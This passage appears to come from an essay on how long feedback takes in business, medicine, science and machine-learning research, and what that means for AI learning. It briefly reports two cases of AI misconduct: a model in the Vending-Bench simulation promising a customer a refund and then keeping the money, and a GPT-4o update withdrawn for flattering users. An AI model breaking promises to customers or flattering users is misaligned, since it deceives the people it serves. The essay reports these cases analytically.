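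There is much less evidence that any of this carries over to real companies. *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 32 studies of people who built or used such simulations. Most measured understanding, and only eight measured how well people made decisions. Studies of whether simulations improve real decisions were rare. One encouraging result is that people didn't need to understand the whole system to manage it well, as long as they understood its most important parts.

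### Do founders improve with repetition?

Founders who start several companies can repeat the whole task, but few do so more than a handful of times. In *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship* (2010), Paul Gompers, Anna Kovner and colleagues studied founders backed by venture capital and counted a company as a success if it went public. Founders who had succeeded before had about a 30% chance of succeeding again, compared with about 20% for first-time founders and those who had failed before.

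This pattern could arise without anyone learning anything, if some founders were more likely to succeed from the start. Suppose half of all founders always have a 10% chance of success and the other half always have a 32% chance, so the average is 21%. About three-quarters of those who succeed the first time are from the better half, and 27% of first-time successes will succeed again. Among those who fail the first time, between 19% and 20% will succeed the next time.

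Gompers and colleagues found that successful founders were particularly good at choosing the right industry and year. Of the computer companies founded in 1983, 52% eventually went public, compared with 18% of those founded in 1985. A founder who chose well once was more likely to do so again, which suggests some skill. But the researchers think that a reputation for good timing attracts customers and suppliers, so the first success may help cause the second.

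Reputation seems to explain much of the corresponding pattern among investors. Ramana Nanda, Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson found in *The Persistent Effect of Initial Success* (2020) that venture capital firms with early successes continued to do better for a while. These firms got access to better deals, probably because founders wanted well-known investors, but they didn't keep their ability to pick the right places and times. Early luck can therefore give a firm a real advantage that looks like skill.

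Francine Lafontaine and Kathryn Shaw found better evidence of learning in *Serial Entrepreneurship* (2016), which follows small retail businesses in Texas from 1990 to 2011. Owners who had run a shop before kept their next one open longer, and the pattern remained when the researchers compared successive shops with the same owner. That comparison rules out fixed differences in talent as the explanation, but it doesn't rule out every other explanation. Owners of small shops also see sales figures every day, so they may be learning mostly from those.

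People can learn the wrong lesson from failure, as players did in the beer game. J.P. Eggers and Lin Song found in *Dealing with Failure* (2015) that founders whose first company failed often started their next one in a different industry. They tended to blame the environment for the failure, and switching industries made their knowledge of the old one less useful.

### Replacing distant results with quicker ones

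Managers can judge much of their work without waiting for the company's eventual profits. A production manager can count defects today, and a sales manager can see next week whether a new script works. If most of the job consists of such tasks, an AI manager could learn most of it from quick feedback.

The best evidence for this comes from a randomised trial with 17 large textile firms near Mumbai, India, which Nicholas Bloom, Benn Eifert and colleagues report in *Does Management Matter?* (2013). Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every firm, then four more months at 11 randomly chosen firms helping managers adopt practices from a list of 38. For example, staff recorded defects and machine breakdowns, and managers met daily to discuss them.

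Productivity rose by 17% in the first year compared with the control group, as the mills had fewer defects and kept less inventory. Within three years, the firms that received the extra help had opened more plants. The control group showed how similar firms did without the changes, a comparison that managers normally lack. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (2020), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found that nine years after the trial the original plants had dropped about half of the new practices but were still well ahead of the control plants.

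In this case, improving the quick measures also improved the slow result. But the consultants brought in practices that factories elsewhere had used for decades, rather than discovering them by trial and error in Mumbai, so people already knew that fewer defects and breakdowns would eventually mean higher profits. The trial also didn't test the firms' basic strategy, and an owner can't use a daily defect count to decide whether to stay in textiles.

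Investment choices are harder to judge by quick measures, but the work still divides into short pieces. In Cotra's venture-capital example, assessing each company is a separate episode. Suppose an assessment takes 20 hours and the company succeeds or fails eight years later. A model that runs only during the assessment uses about 3,500 times less computation per episode than one that runs until the outcome is known.

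Investors also assess many more companies than they invest in. An investor who studies 200 companies a year makes 620 judgments in just over three years, enough to recognise a 55% success rate in the earlier example. They can often find out later what happened to the companies they rejected, which gives them some idea of how investing would have turned out. The results still take eight years to arrive, but a model can train on old cases whose results are known. However, the records may leave out what the investor learned from meeting the founders, and the market may have changed since.

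Cotra suggests that a model could be extremely good at these assessments while people handle long professional relationships. Such a model would be valuable even if it never learned the rest of the job. It would help less with a decision like the second factory, which may have only a few comparable cases in the world.

### AI advisers and AI shopkeepers

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis, Rowan Clarke and colleagues, reports a test of AI business advice on 640 small-business owners in Kenya. For five months, a randomly chosen group could ask an assistant based on GPT-4 for advice over WhatsApp. The others received a standard business guide. On average, access to the assistant did not change revenue or profits. Owners who were already doing well gained 15 to 20%, depending on the version of the paper, and those who were doing badly lost 8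 to 10%.

The assistant received information about results only if the owner mentioned them, and its parameters did not change during the trial. The trial therefore tested GPT-4's existing business knowledge, not whether it could learn to run a business. The value of its advice also depended on the owner asking a sensible question and choosing suggestions that suited the business. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the average effect is weak evidence about current models.

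Other experiments put the model in charge. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee. It receives sales figures every simulated day, and deliveries take a few days. In the original 2025 version, the best model made more money on average than the one person who tried the task, but even good models had runs that collapsed. A typical failure began when the model treated an order as delivered while it was still on its way, whereas beer-game players forgot about goods they had already ordered.

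A second version runs for a simulated year and gives the model $500 to start. In February 2026 Andon Labs reported that Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, against about $5,500 for the previous leader, Gemini 3 Pro. The model can keep notes and adjust its prices as sales come in, so this is evidence that it can use frequent feedback over a long period. It is poor evidence about slow feedback, because almost every decision has visible effects within days or weeks. In one case, the model promised a customer a refund and then decided to keep the money. A real shop might later lose customers' trust by doing this, but the model gets that feedback only if the simulation includes it.

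In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs also let a Claude model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it in the first phase, which lasted about a month in spring 2025. The feedback was quick and clear, because the model could see its sales and balance and customers wrote to it constantly. But the model didn't keep acting on that feedback, and it lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. When someone pointed out that nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees, it announced an end to the discounts, then resumed them within days.

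In the second phase, later in 2025, newer models ran the business with better tools for tracking customers and stock, and weeks with losses became rare. Anthropic credited much of the improvement to procedures, such as making the model check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. As in the Indian mills, people who already knew how to run a business well had made that knowledge part of the daily routine.

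## How long does feedback take in science and medicine, and can AI shorten it?

Scientists can often create the comparison that managers lack. If researchers choose at random which patients get a new drug and which get a placebo, a large difference between the groups is probably due to the drug. But the researchers have to recruit the patients and then wait for the disease to get better or worse, which can take years. AI can cut some of the thinking before and after an experiment from weeks to hours. How much this speeds up a science depends on how long its experiments take.

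### From minutes to decades

The slowest tests in the table below take several million times as long as the fastest. The times are for the test itself, and preparation can add weeks or months.

| Kind of test | Example | Time to a result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A computer checks a finished proof | Seconds to minutes |
| Simulation | The AI model GraphCast makes a ten-day weather forecast | Under a minute |
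| Cell culture | The US National Cancer Institute's long-running screen exposes tumour cells to a compound | 48 hours |
| Animal study | Safety tests for drugs that people will take for years | 6 to 9 months, or 2 years for cancer risk in rats |
| Clinical trial | One of the three usual phases | 1.5 to 2.5 years |
| Long-term outcome | Evidence that the HPV vaccine prevents cervical cancer | 14 years after approval |

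The GraphCast time comes from Lam and colleagues' *Learning skillful medium-range global weather forecasting* (2023). The animal figures follow international drug-testing guidelines. The trial figures are industry estimates from Paul, Mytelka and colleagues' *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010).

A simulation gives quick feedback only if it is accurate. GraphCast makes a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute, but checking the whole forecast against the actual weather takes ten days. Its developers avoided that wait by training it on 39 years of past weather, but few sciences have such a complete record.

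Long-term outcomes are the hardest to speed up. US regulators approved the first HPV vaccine in 2006, after trials showed that it prevented precancerous changes in the cervix. Cancer usually takes many more years to develop. Lei, Ploner and colleagues (2020), in *HPV Vaccination and the Risk of Invasive Cervical Cancer*, followed almost 1.7 million Swedish women and found that those vaccinated before the age of 17 had 88% less cervical cancer than unvaccinated women.

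### Old problems with quick feedback

Mathematics has some of the fastest feedback because a computer can check a proof. Mathematicians write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and software checks that each step follows from the ones before. Lean's creator, de Moura, explains in *Lean* (2026) that the result depends only on a small trusted core of the program, and that other software can check the proof independently. This helps because no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on, a problem that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck".

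In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science on which the main result had not advanced for at least a decade. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost at under $2,000 per problem and published formal proofs in Lean.

A much larger release followed in October. *New Math from OpenAI* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 of the problems, or about 9%. The Xena Project, which promotes Lean among mathematicians, found that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer could check. People have to check the remaining 400 or so by reading them. Retraction Watch reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts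 the day after posting them because of a sign error.

These problems stayed open for a long time because nobody had found the right idea, not because ideas were slow to test. An AI system can try thousands of approaches to a 50-year-old problem and find out within minutes whether a finished proof works. A problem's age is therefore a poor guide to its feedback horizon.

Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement it is given. A person still has to check that this statement means what mathematicians intended, and Lean does not assess whether the result is important. *AI-assisted science* (Reece, 2026) reports that OpenAI described manuscripts in mathematics, computer science and physics as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. It may take years to find out whether a new technique is useful for other problems.

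### One drug from target to approval

Imatinib, a drug for chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, went through nearly every kind of test in the table. In 1960 two researchers in Philadelphia noticed an abnormally small chromosome in patients' cancer cells. Thirty years later, experiments showed that a gene this abnormality creates could cause a similar disease in mice. The gene produces an enzyme that never switches off, so a drug that blocked the enzyme might stop the cancer. Researchers did a lot of thinking in those three decades, but they also had to wait for genetic tools that did not exist in 1960.

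By the early 1990s, chemists at the drug company Ciba-Geigy had made and tested a long series of molecules that block such enzymes. One of them, imatinib, killed leukaemia cells in laboratory dishes, an experiment that takes days. The first patient did not take it until June 1998. In between, the company tested it on animals, dealt with side effects in dogs and debated whether such a rare disease was worth the investment.

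The trials were quick because patients responded quickly. *Efficacy and Safety of a Specific Inhibitor of the BCR-ABL Tyrosine Kinase* (Druker, Talpaz and colleagues, 2001) reports that blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients on at least 300 milligrams a day, usually within four weeks. More than 1,000 patients joined the next round of trials. US regulators approved the drug in May 2001, less than three years after the first patient took it and about ten weeks after the company applied.

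Most drugs take much longer. Paul and colleagues estimated typical times using data from large drug companies:

| Stage | Typical time | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding molecules that act on the target | 1 year | Laboratory screening |
| Turning one into a usable drug | 3.5 years | Designing, making and testing variants |
| Safety tests before human use | 1 year | Waiting for animals to respond |
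| Phase I: safety and dose in people | 1.5 years | Enrolling and observing volunteers |
| Phase II: first evidence that it works | 2.5 years | Enrolling patients and waiting for them to respond |
| Phase III: confirmation in a larger group | 2.5 years | The same, with more patients |
| Approval | 1.5 years | Preparing and reviewing the application |

The total is 13.5 years. If AI cut the time for the first two stages and the approval process to zero, the drug would still take 7.5 years, so development would be less than twice as fast. That assumption is generous, because the first two stages include a lot of laboratory work.

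### Why trials take so long

Trials that measure survival usually end when enough patients have died for the researchers to compare the groups. If half the patients get the drug, the number of deaths needed is approximately

n = 31.4 / (ln r)<sup>2</sup>

where r is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the placebo group. The constant gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none.

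If a drug cuts the death rate by 20%, a trial needs about 630 deaths to confirm the benefit. With 5,000 patients and 5% of those on placebo dying each year, that takes about 2.8 years after everyone has enrolled. If the drug halves the death rate, the trial needs only about 65 deaths, which take about four months. If AI helps researchers find drugs that work much better, they can confirm the benefit much sooner, even though AI can't make a disease progress faster.

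Enrolling patients in a clinical trial often takes longer than treating them. Many trials accept only patients with a particular stage of a disease and no other serious illness, so hospitals have to search their records for suitable people. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could do much of this searching. That would shorten trials without requiring any scientific discovery, although trials for rare diseases would still be limited by the small number of patients.

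### When an early signal can replace the outcome

Researchers can also measure a surrogate endpoint, which changes sooner than the outcome patients ultimately care about and stands in for it. Examples include blood pressure, tumour size and the precancerous changes in the HPV trials. Regulators approved imatinib because of its effects on blood and bone marrow, before anyone knew how long patients would live. Those early signals turned out to be reliable. *Long-Term Outcomes of Imatinib Treatment for Chronic Myeloid Leukemia* (Hochhaus, Larson and colleagues, 2017) reports that about 83% of the patients assigned to imatinib in a later trial were alive after ten years.

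Surrogates can also be badly wrong. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra heartbeats, so doctors prescribed them. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) reports a trial that included only patients whose extra heartbeats the drugs had suppressed. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

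The extra heartbeats were partly a sign of damage that the drugs did not repair, and the drugs could themselves cause a fatal heart rhythm. In general, a surrogate fails if a treatment changes the sign without changing the disease, or if it harms patients in a way that the surrogate doesn't measure. Even if patients with better readings live longer, a treatment that improves the reading may not lengthen their lives.

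Cancer drugs often reach patients before researchers know whether they extend survival. *Cancer Drugs Approved on the Basis of a Surrogate End Point* (Kim and Prasad, 2015) examined 36 US approvals from 2008 to 2012. After a median of more than four years, trials had shown that 5 of the drugs extended survival and had failed to show this for 18. The other 13 had no reported survival results. Some of the 18 may still help patients live longer, because patients in the placebo group often switch to the new drug once their cancer gets worse, and this makes a difference in survival harder to detect.

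An AI system that learns medicine from surrogate outcomes would get much more feedback, but it would also learn from surrogates that are misleading. If developers had trained one to suppress extra heartbeats, it would have recommended flecainide, which suppressed them but increased deaths among patients who had had heart attacks. To find out which surrogates to trust, researchers have to run trials long enough to observe the outcome itself.

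### What the Covid-19 vaccine trials compressed

Vaccines normally take many years to develop, but the first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and Moderna settled on a vaccine design within days. The first volunteer received it in March. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their vaccine in late July, announced in November that it worked, and received emergency approval in the UK on 2 December.

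The vaccine designers were quick partly because others had spent years studying related coronaviruses. Most of the other time savings had little to do with scientific thinking. Governments paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. Companies overlapped trial phases that normally follow one another, and regulators reviewed data as it arrived.

The trial itself was quick because it was large and the virus was widespread. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine* (Polack, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) reports that about 43,500 people took part. There were 162 cases of Covid-19 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented about 95% of cases. If infections had been a tenth as common, the same number of cases would have taken about ten times as long to accumulate.

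Other delays remained. Volunteers had to wait three weeks between doses, and US regulators wanted about two months of safety data after the second. The trials quickly showed whether the vaccines prevented illness in the first few months, but nobody could learn in four months how well they would protect people after a year. Heart inflammation, a rare side effect mostly in young men, became clear only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

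### Robots that run an AI system's experiments

In some kinds of laboratory work, AI can now choose an experiment, have robots run it and use the results to choose the next one. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report how OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory in Boston to find a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis. This method makes proteins using the contents of broken-open bacteria instead of living cells.

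GPT-5 designed plates that each tested 78 recipes, with four copies of every recipe. Software rejected designs that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots mixed the ingredients, left them to react for about 20 hours and measured how much of a fluorescent protein each mixture had produced. GPT-5 then analysed the results and designed the next round.

After six rounds and 480 plates, the best recipe produced protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and the yield was 27% higher. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different recipes, while OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost* reports more than 36,000.

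The six rounds took six months, or about a month each. The reaction takes 20 hours, less than 3% of a month, so the biology did not limit the pace. Robots had to process an average of 80 plates per round, and people had to solve problems that GPT-5 and the robots couldn't. At first, supposedly identical reactions often gave very different results. Staff changed the stock solutions so the robots could measure them more accurately, which reduced the typical variation to 17%. They also bought new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested.

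It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. Performance jumped in the fourth round, but by then the researchers had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. They had also given GPT-5 internet access, more detailed data and the paper describing the recipe it was meant to beat. Smith and colleagues compare their result with that recipe, not with what human scientists could have achieved using the same robots. The experiment is good evidence that an AI system can run this kind of loop, but not that it needs fewer rounds than people do.

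OpenAI argues that iteration is the bottleneck in much of life science, and that robotic laboratories can remove this bottleneck. This is plausible for chemical reactions that finish overnight. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026), James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, says that automated laboratories are still limited mostly to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Even perfect automation would not shorten a two-year study in rats.

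### An AI-designed drug reaches phase III

Rentosertib is one of the best tests so far of how much AI shortens drug development. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose its target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) reports that it took about 18 months to go from identifying the target to choosing a drug candidate. Paul and colleagues put the typical time for the corresponding stages at 4.5 years, so AI may have saved about three years, although it isn't fair to compare a single successful project with an average.

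The clinical stages have gone much more slowly. Insilico gave the drug to its first volunteers in late 2021 and to the first patients in a phase II trial in 2023. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports the results of that trial, which randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to one of three doses or a placebo. Treatment lasted only 12 weeks for each patient, but Insilico needed well over a year to get from the first patient to the first results.

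The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath, a common surrogate endpoint for this disease. On average, this volume rose by 98 millilitres in the 18 patients who took the highest daily dose all at once, and fell by 20 millilitres in the 17 on placebo. The difference is encouraging, but the groups were small and the confidence intervals overlapped. The trial also lasted only twelve weeks, which is too short to show whether the drug helps people live longer.

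*Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reported in July that rentosertib was moving to phase III. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in that trial had taken the drug. Human testing has lasted almost five years, more than three times as long as it took to find the drug.

### More ideas than laboratories can test

AI can also produce findings that researchers then have to explain through laboratory work. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 agents running its Claude models had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system does, according to CNN. To find out, researchers will have to produce the enzymes and test them. Claude's contribution to the discovery is also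 disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, formerly a doctoral researcher at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the finding was essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude.

Other systems do the early stages of research quickly. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes Co-Scientist, from Google DeepMind, and Robin, from the nonprofit FutureHouse. Both took hours to do the reading, hypothesis-building and data analysis that would take a research team weeks or months. Robin identified a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness, but researchers still have to test whether it works in patients.

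A survey suggests this imbalance is already common. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) asked 637 scientists in the UK and the US how AI had changed their work. The scientists reported saving an average of nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years.

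According to Codreanu, 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its work. He told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that researchers in computational fields can test an idea on a computer, whereas in physical fields checking the model's output often means doing the experiment. Scientists in health and the life sciences spent the largest share of their saved time on such checks.

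The figures are based on scientists' beliefs about their own work, and Hall notes that recruiting through online panels may have attracted unusually heavy users of AI. Codreanu and colleagues also didn't measure the quality of the untested hypotheses. A longer list is no use if the extra ideas are worse, but if many are good, choosing which to test first becomes more valuable, and AI might help with that too.

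### Can intelligence make up for slow experiments?

In his influential 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says he thinks AI could achieve 50 to 100 years' worth of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. He accepts that other factors can limit how much intelligence helps, including the speed of biological processes in cells and animals, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human rules and the laws of physics. But he expects a sufficiently intelligent system to find ways around many of these limits over time, for example by designing better experiments or inventing new ways to measure what happens inside cells.

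Much of his case depends on a few discoveries that make many later ones possible. CRISPR is his best-known example. Researchers had known about the DNA sequences since the 1980s but took about 25 years to turn the system into a gene-editing tool. If they could have made the connection much earlier with what they knew, a lack of insight was holding biology back. The unexplained enzymes that Claude found would be a good test of this, because researchers have the DNA data but don't understand what the enzymes do.

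Better prediction could also make some experiments unnecessary. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold takes minutes to predict a protein structure that might take a laboratory months or years to determine. But AlphaFold learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. No comparable dataset exists for how human bodies respond to new drugs, because only a few dozen are approved each year and companies often don't publish their failures.

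Even imperfect prediction would help companies choose which drugs to test. In Paul and colleagues' estimates, 54% of drugs succeed in phase I, 34% in phase II, 70% in phase III and 91% at approval. Multiplying these gives about a 12% chance that a drug entering human trials will reach patients. If AI doubled the phase II success rate to 68%, the overall chance would rise to 23%, but each successful drug would take just as long to develop. To reduce that time, prediction has to replace or shorten a trial.

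Economic estimates can hide this distinction. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses about 207,000 research sessions and models the effect of AI automating every part of science that isn't physical. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), research output on a fixed budget would rise 15- to 16-fold in some computational fields, but only three- to fourfold in laboratory sciences, where researchers spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If the same researchers spent all their time on physical work, they could do 1 / 0.4 = 2.5 times as much of it. The estimate is higher, presumably because the money saved on other work could pay for more experiments. But the 40% measures researchers' time, and a scientist who waits two years for a result may spend very little time working on it. Output in the model can therefore triple even if every experiment takes as long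 as before.

People who expect trials to remain the limit can cite rentosertib and Anthropic's own *Claude accelerates protein design*, which attributes many drug development delays to policy and operations. Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs have small effects, which take many patients to detect. The calculation of how many deaths a trial must observe supports him, as do imatinib and the Covid-19 vaccines. For a disease that responds within weeks, a much better drug could go from first volunteer to approval in two or three years, which is consistent with his forecast.

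It is harder to see how this would work for treatments that prevent dementia or cancer decades later, or that slow ageing. Scientists seem to expect less than Amodei does. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports an OpenAI survey of academic scientists who had signed up for expanded access to ChatGPT. For an important discovery that would take ten years without AI, 72% expected AI to save at least three years, but only 21.6% expected seven or more (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026).

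Amodei acknowledges the difficulty with ageing and suggests that the most important missing tool may be a reliable early measure of how fast a person is ageing. With such a measure, researchers could test a treatment in a year or two instead of waiting for people to die. But they would first need good evidence that a treatment which slows ageing by this measure also makes people live longer, and some of that evidence can only come from people who have lived for decades after treatment.

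## How long does an experiment take in machine learning research?

Machine learning experiments run on computers, and the shortest take a few minutes. But training a very large model takes months, so researchers try most ideas on small models first. How quickly they learn what works therefore depends on how well results from small models predict results from large ones.

### The time and cost of each kind of experiment

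Some experiments only measure how fast a program runs. Tobias Lütke, Shopify's chief executive, used an AI agent to speed up Liquid, the company's software for building web pages from templates. Willison reports that the agent made it 53% faster in about 120 experiments over two days. That averages at most 24 minutes per experiment, including the time the agent spent changing the code.

Training runs usually need GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. A GPU costs about $3 an hour, according to *nanochat*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's program for training small language models, so a five-minute run on one GPU costs 25 cents. On eight GPUs, nanochat can train a model as good as GPT-2 in 1.8 hours for $43. Training the original GPT-2 in 2019 took OpenAI a week and cost about $43,000.

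To predict how a method will work in a large model, researchers can train a series of smaller ones and extend the trend. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) used models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and needed 256 runs at each size to get an accurate trend. The smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU. Larger models also train on more data, so compute grows with the square of model size, and the largest models take up to 64 hours. With four sizes, the series takes up to 21,760 GPU-hours and costs up to $65,000. If every run has its own GPU, the series finishes in under three days, but on eight GPUs it could take almost four months.

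Reinforcement learning usually comes after pretraining. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that the run behind its R1-Zero model took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs and cost roughly $200,000. That was in early 2025, and newer runs are probably much larger.

Pretraining a frontier model takes longer. GPT-4's training took 90 to 100 days, according to Lee. One run on nanochat's *Leaderboard* used 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP and cost about $73. At the same price per operation, the 2 or 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP used to train GPT-4 would cost roughly $35 million to $50 million.

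The developer then has to find out whether the model is useful to people. Some problems show up within days. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users. The small group who had tried it beforehand had seemed to like it. Measuring whether a model helps people do their jobs takes longer. The trial of GPT-4 with business owners in Kenya lasted five months.

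| Kind of experiment | Example | Time to a result | Approximate cost | Cycles a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing a piece of code | Liquid | Up to 24 minutes | Very low | 22,000 |
| Short training run | Five minutes on one GPU | 5 minutes | $0.25 | 105,000 |
| Complete small model | GPT-2 quality with nanochat | 1.8 hours | $43 | 4,900 |
| Series of small models | 1,024 runs, each on its own GPU | Up to 2.7 days | Up to $65,000 | 140 |
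| Reinforcement learning | DeepSeek's R1-Zero | 8 days | $200,000 | 44 |
| Frontier pretraining | GPT-4 | 90 to 100 days | $35 million to $50 million | 4 |
| Usefulness after release | GPT-4 in Kenya | 5 months | Not known | 2 |

The last column assumes that each experiment starts as soon as the previous one ends. Running experiments in parallel produces more results but no extra cycles.

### How laboratories screen ideas

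Suppose a researcher thinks of a new way to arrange the layers of a network. They first train a small model with the new arrangement and another without it. If the new arrangement works better, they repeat the comparison on a larger model with more data, and then on an even larger one. The laboratory uses the idea in its main training run only if the gain persists. It also has to test the idea with its other planned changes, because two changes that each help may not help when combined.

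Karpathy expects agents to do much of this work at every leading laboratory. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his description of a group of agents that tune small models and promote the most promising ideas to "increasingly larger scales". Karpathy already applies a similar rule to nanochat, accepting a change only if it works for models of every depth.

This screening takes much less compute with small models. Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run of a model with a billion parameters uses as much compute as 64 runs at 134 million parameters, or 1,024 runs at 34 million. With the compute for three runs at a billion parameters, a laboratory could try 1,024 ideas at 34 million, retest the best 64 at 134 million, and train the best of those at a billion.

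But a fair test of an idea usually takes more than one run. Before training, researchers choose settings called hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, which determines how far each update moves the model's parameters. A new method may look worse than the old one only because its settings are wrong. If each idea needs 256 runs to find good settings, the money for the first stage pays for testing four ideas instead of 1,024.

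### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 Karpathy published autoresearch, a program that lets an AI agent run the first stage of screening by itself. The agent gets about 630 lines of code for training a small language model and a page of instructions in plain English. It changes the code, trains a model for exactly five minutes on one GPU, and measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't seen. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. If the score improves, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the previous version and tries something else.

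In *autoresearch*, Karpathy (2026) says to expect about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight. The technology site VentureBeat reports that his agent completed 126 in one night and lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697. The fixed five-minute limit on training lets researchers compare very different changes, such as a larger model and a new learning rate. However, a faster GPU gets through more training in that time, so people with different hardware can't compare their results.

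Karpathy then left an agent working on a 12-layer model for two days. He reported on the social network X that the agent had tried about 700 changes and that about 20 had helped. When he applied those changes to a 24-layer model, the time needed to reach GPT-2's quality on eight GPUs fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Both times also appear on his leaderboard for nanochat, where he credits all of the improvements to the agent. He doesn't give the number of experiments there, but says that he used a private version of autoresearch. That may explain how the agent tried so many changes in two days, since 12 experiments an hour would give only 576. The larger model reached the target with about 8% less training text, which accounts for most of the time saved.

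A change of training data five days earlier had helped more. Karpathy had switched nanochat to a dataset that another contributor had found, which cut the time by 27%, from 2.76 hours to 2.02. He had tried other datasets many times without success. The public version of autoresearch doesn't let the agent change the data, so the agent couldn't have found this improvement.

Some critics told Karpathy that he had reinvented AutoML, older methods that automatically search for good model designs and settings. He replied that those methods were far weaker, because a language model can write arbitrary code and learn from its earlier experiments. The leaderboard result partly supports him, since he had thought nanochat was already well tuned.

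It is less clear how much the same loop would improve a frontier model. Karpathy acknowledges that the training code at leading laboratories is far larger and more complicated. METR (2026) cautions that agents may find good solutions to "toy" problems without being able to improve these laboratories' highly optimised algorithms. The agent in autoresearch also had a clear goal and a score every few minutes, so its success is little evidence that agents have the judgement to choose a research direction.

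### Gains that shrink, vanish or appear only at scale

Optimizers are a good test of whether results from small models carry over to larger ones. An optimizer is the rule that turns the training signal into changes to a model's parameters. Most developers have used one called AdamW, and many papers describe alternatives that supposedly train models up to twice as fast. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared AdamW with ten alternatives after carefully tuning all of them. On models with 0.1 billion parameters, the best alternatives were up to 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, measured by the amount of text needed to reach the same prediction error. On models with 1.2 billion parameters, they were only 1.1 times as fast.

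Many of the larger claims came from unfair comparisons. Wen and colleagues made AdamW itself up to twice as fast by changing only the learning rate in a popular recipe. They also found that the ranking of two optimizers could reverse late in training. Such reversals are a problem for any method that judges ideas by very short runs, because a change that helps in the first five minutes may do nothing for the finished model.

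Other gains disappear when the model's size or architecture changes. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that some optimizers that use only the direction of each update, not its size, could beat AdamW when the model processed a lot of text between updates, but the advantage did not persist in larger models. *OmniOpt* (2026) tested two modifications to an optimizer called Muon. In standard language models with 350 million and one billion parameters, both modifications helped, and they worked best together. In a model with a different architecture, each helped alone, but using both was worse than using only the better one.

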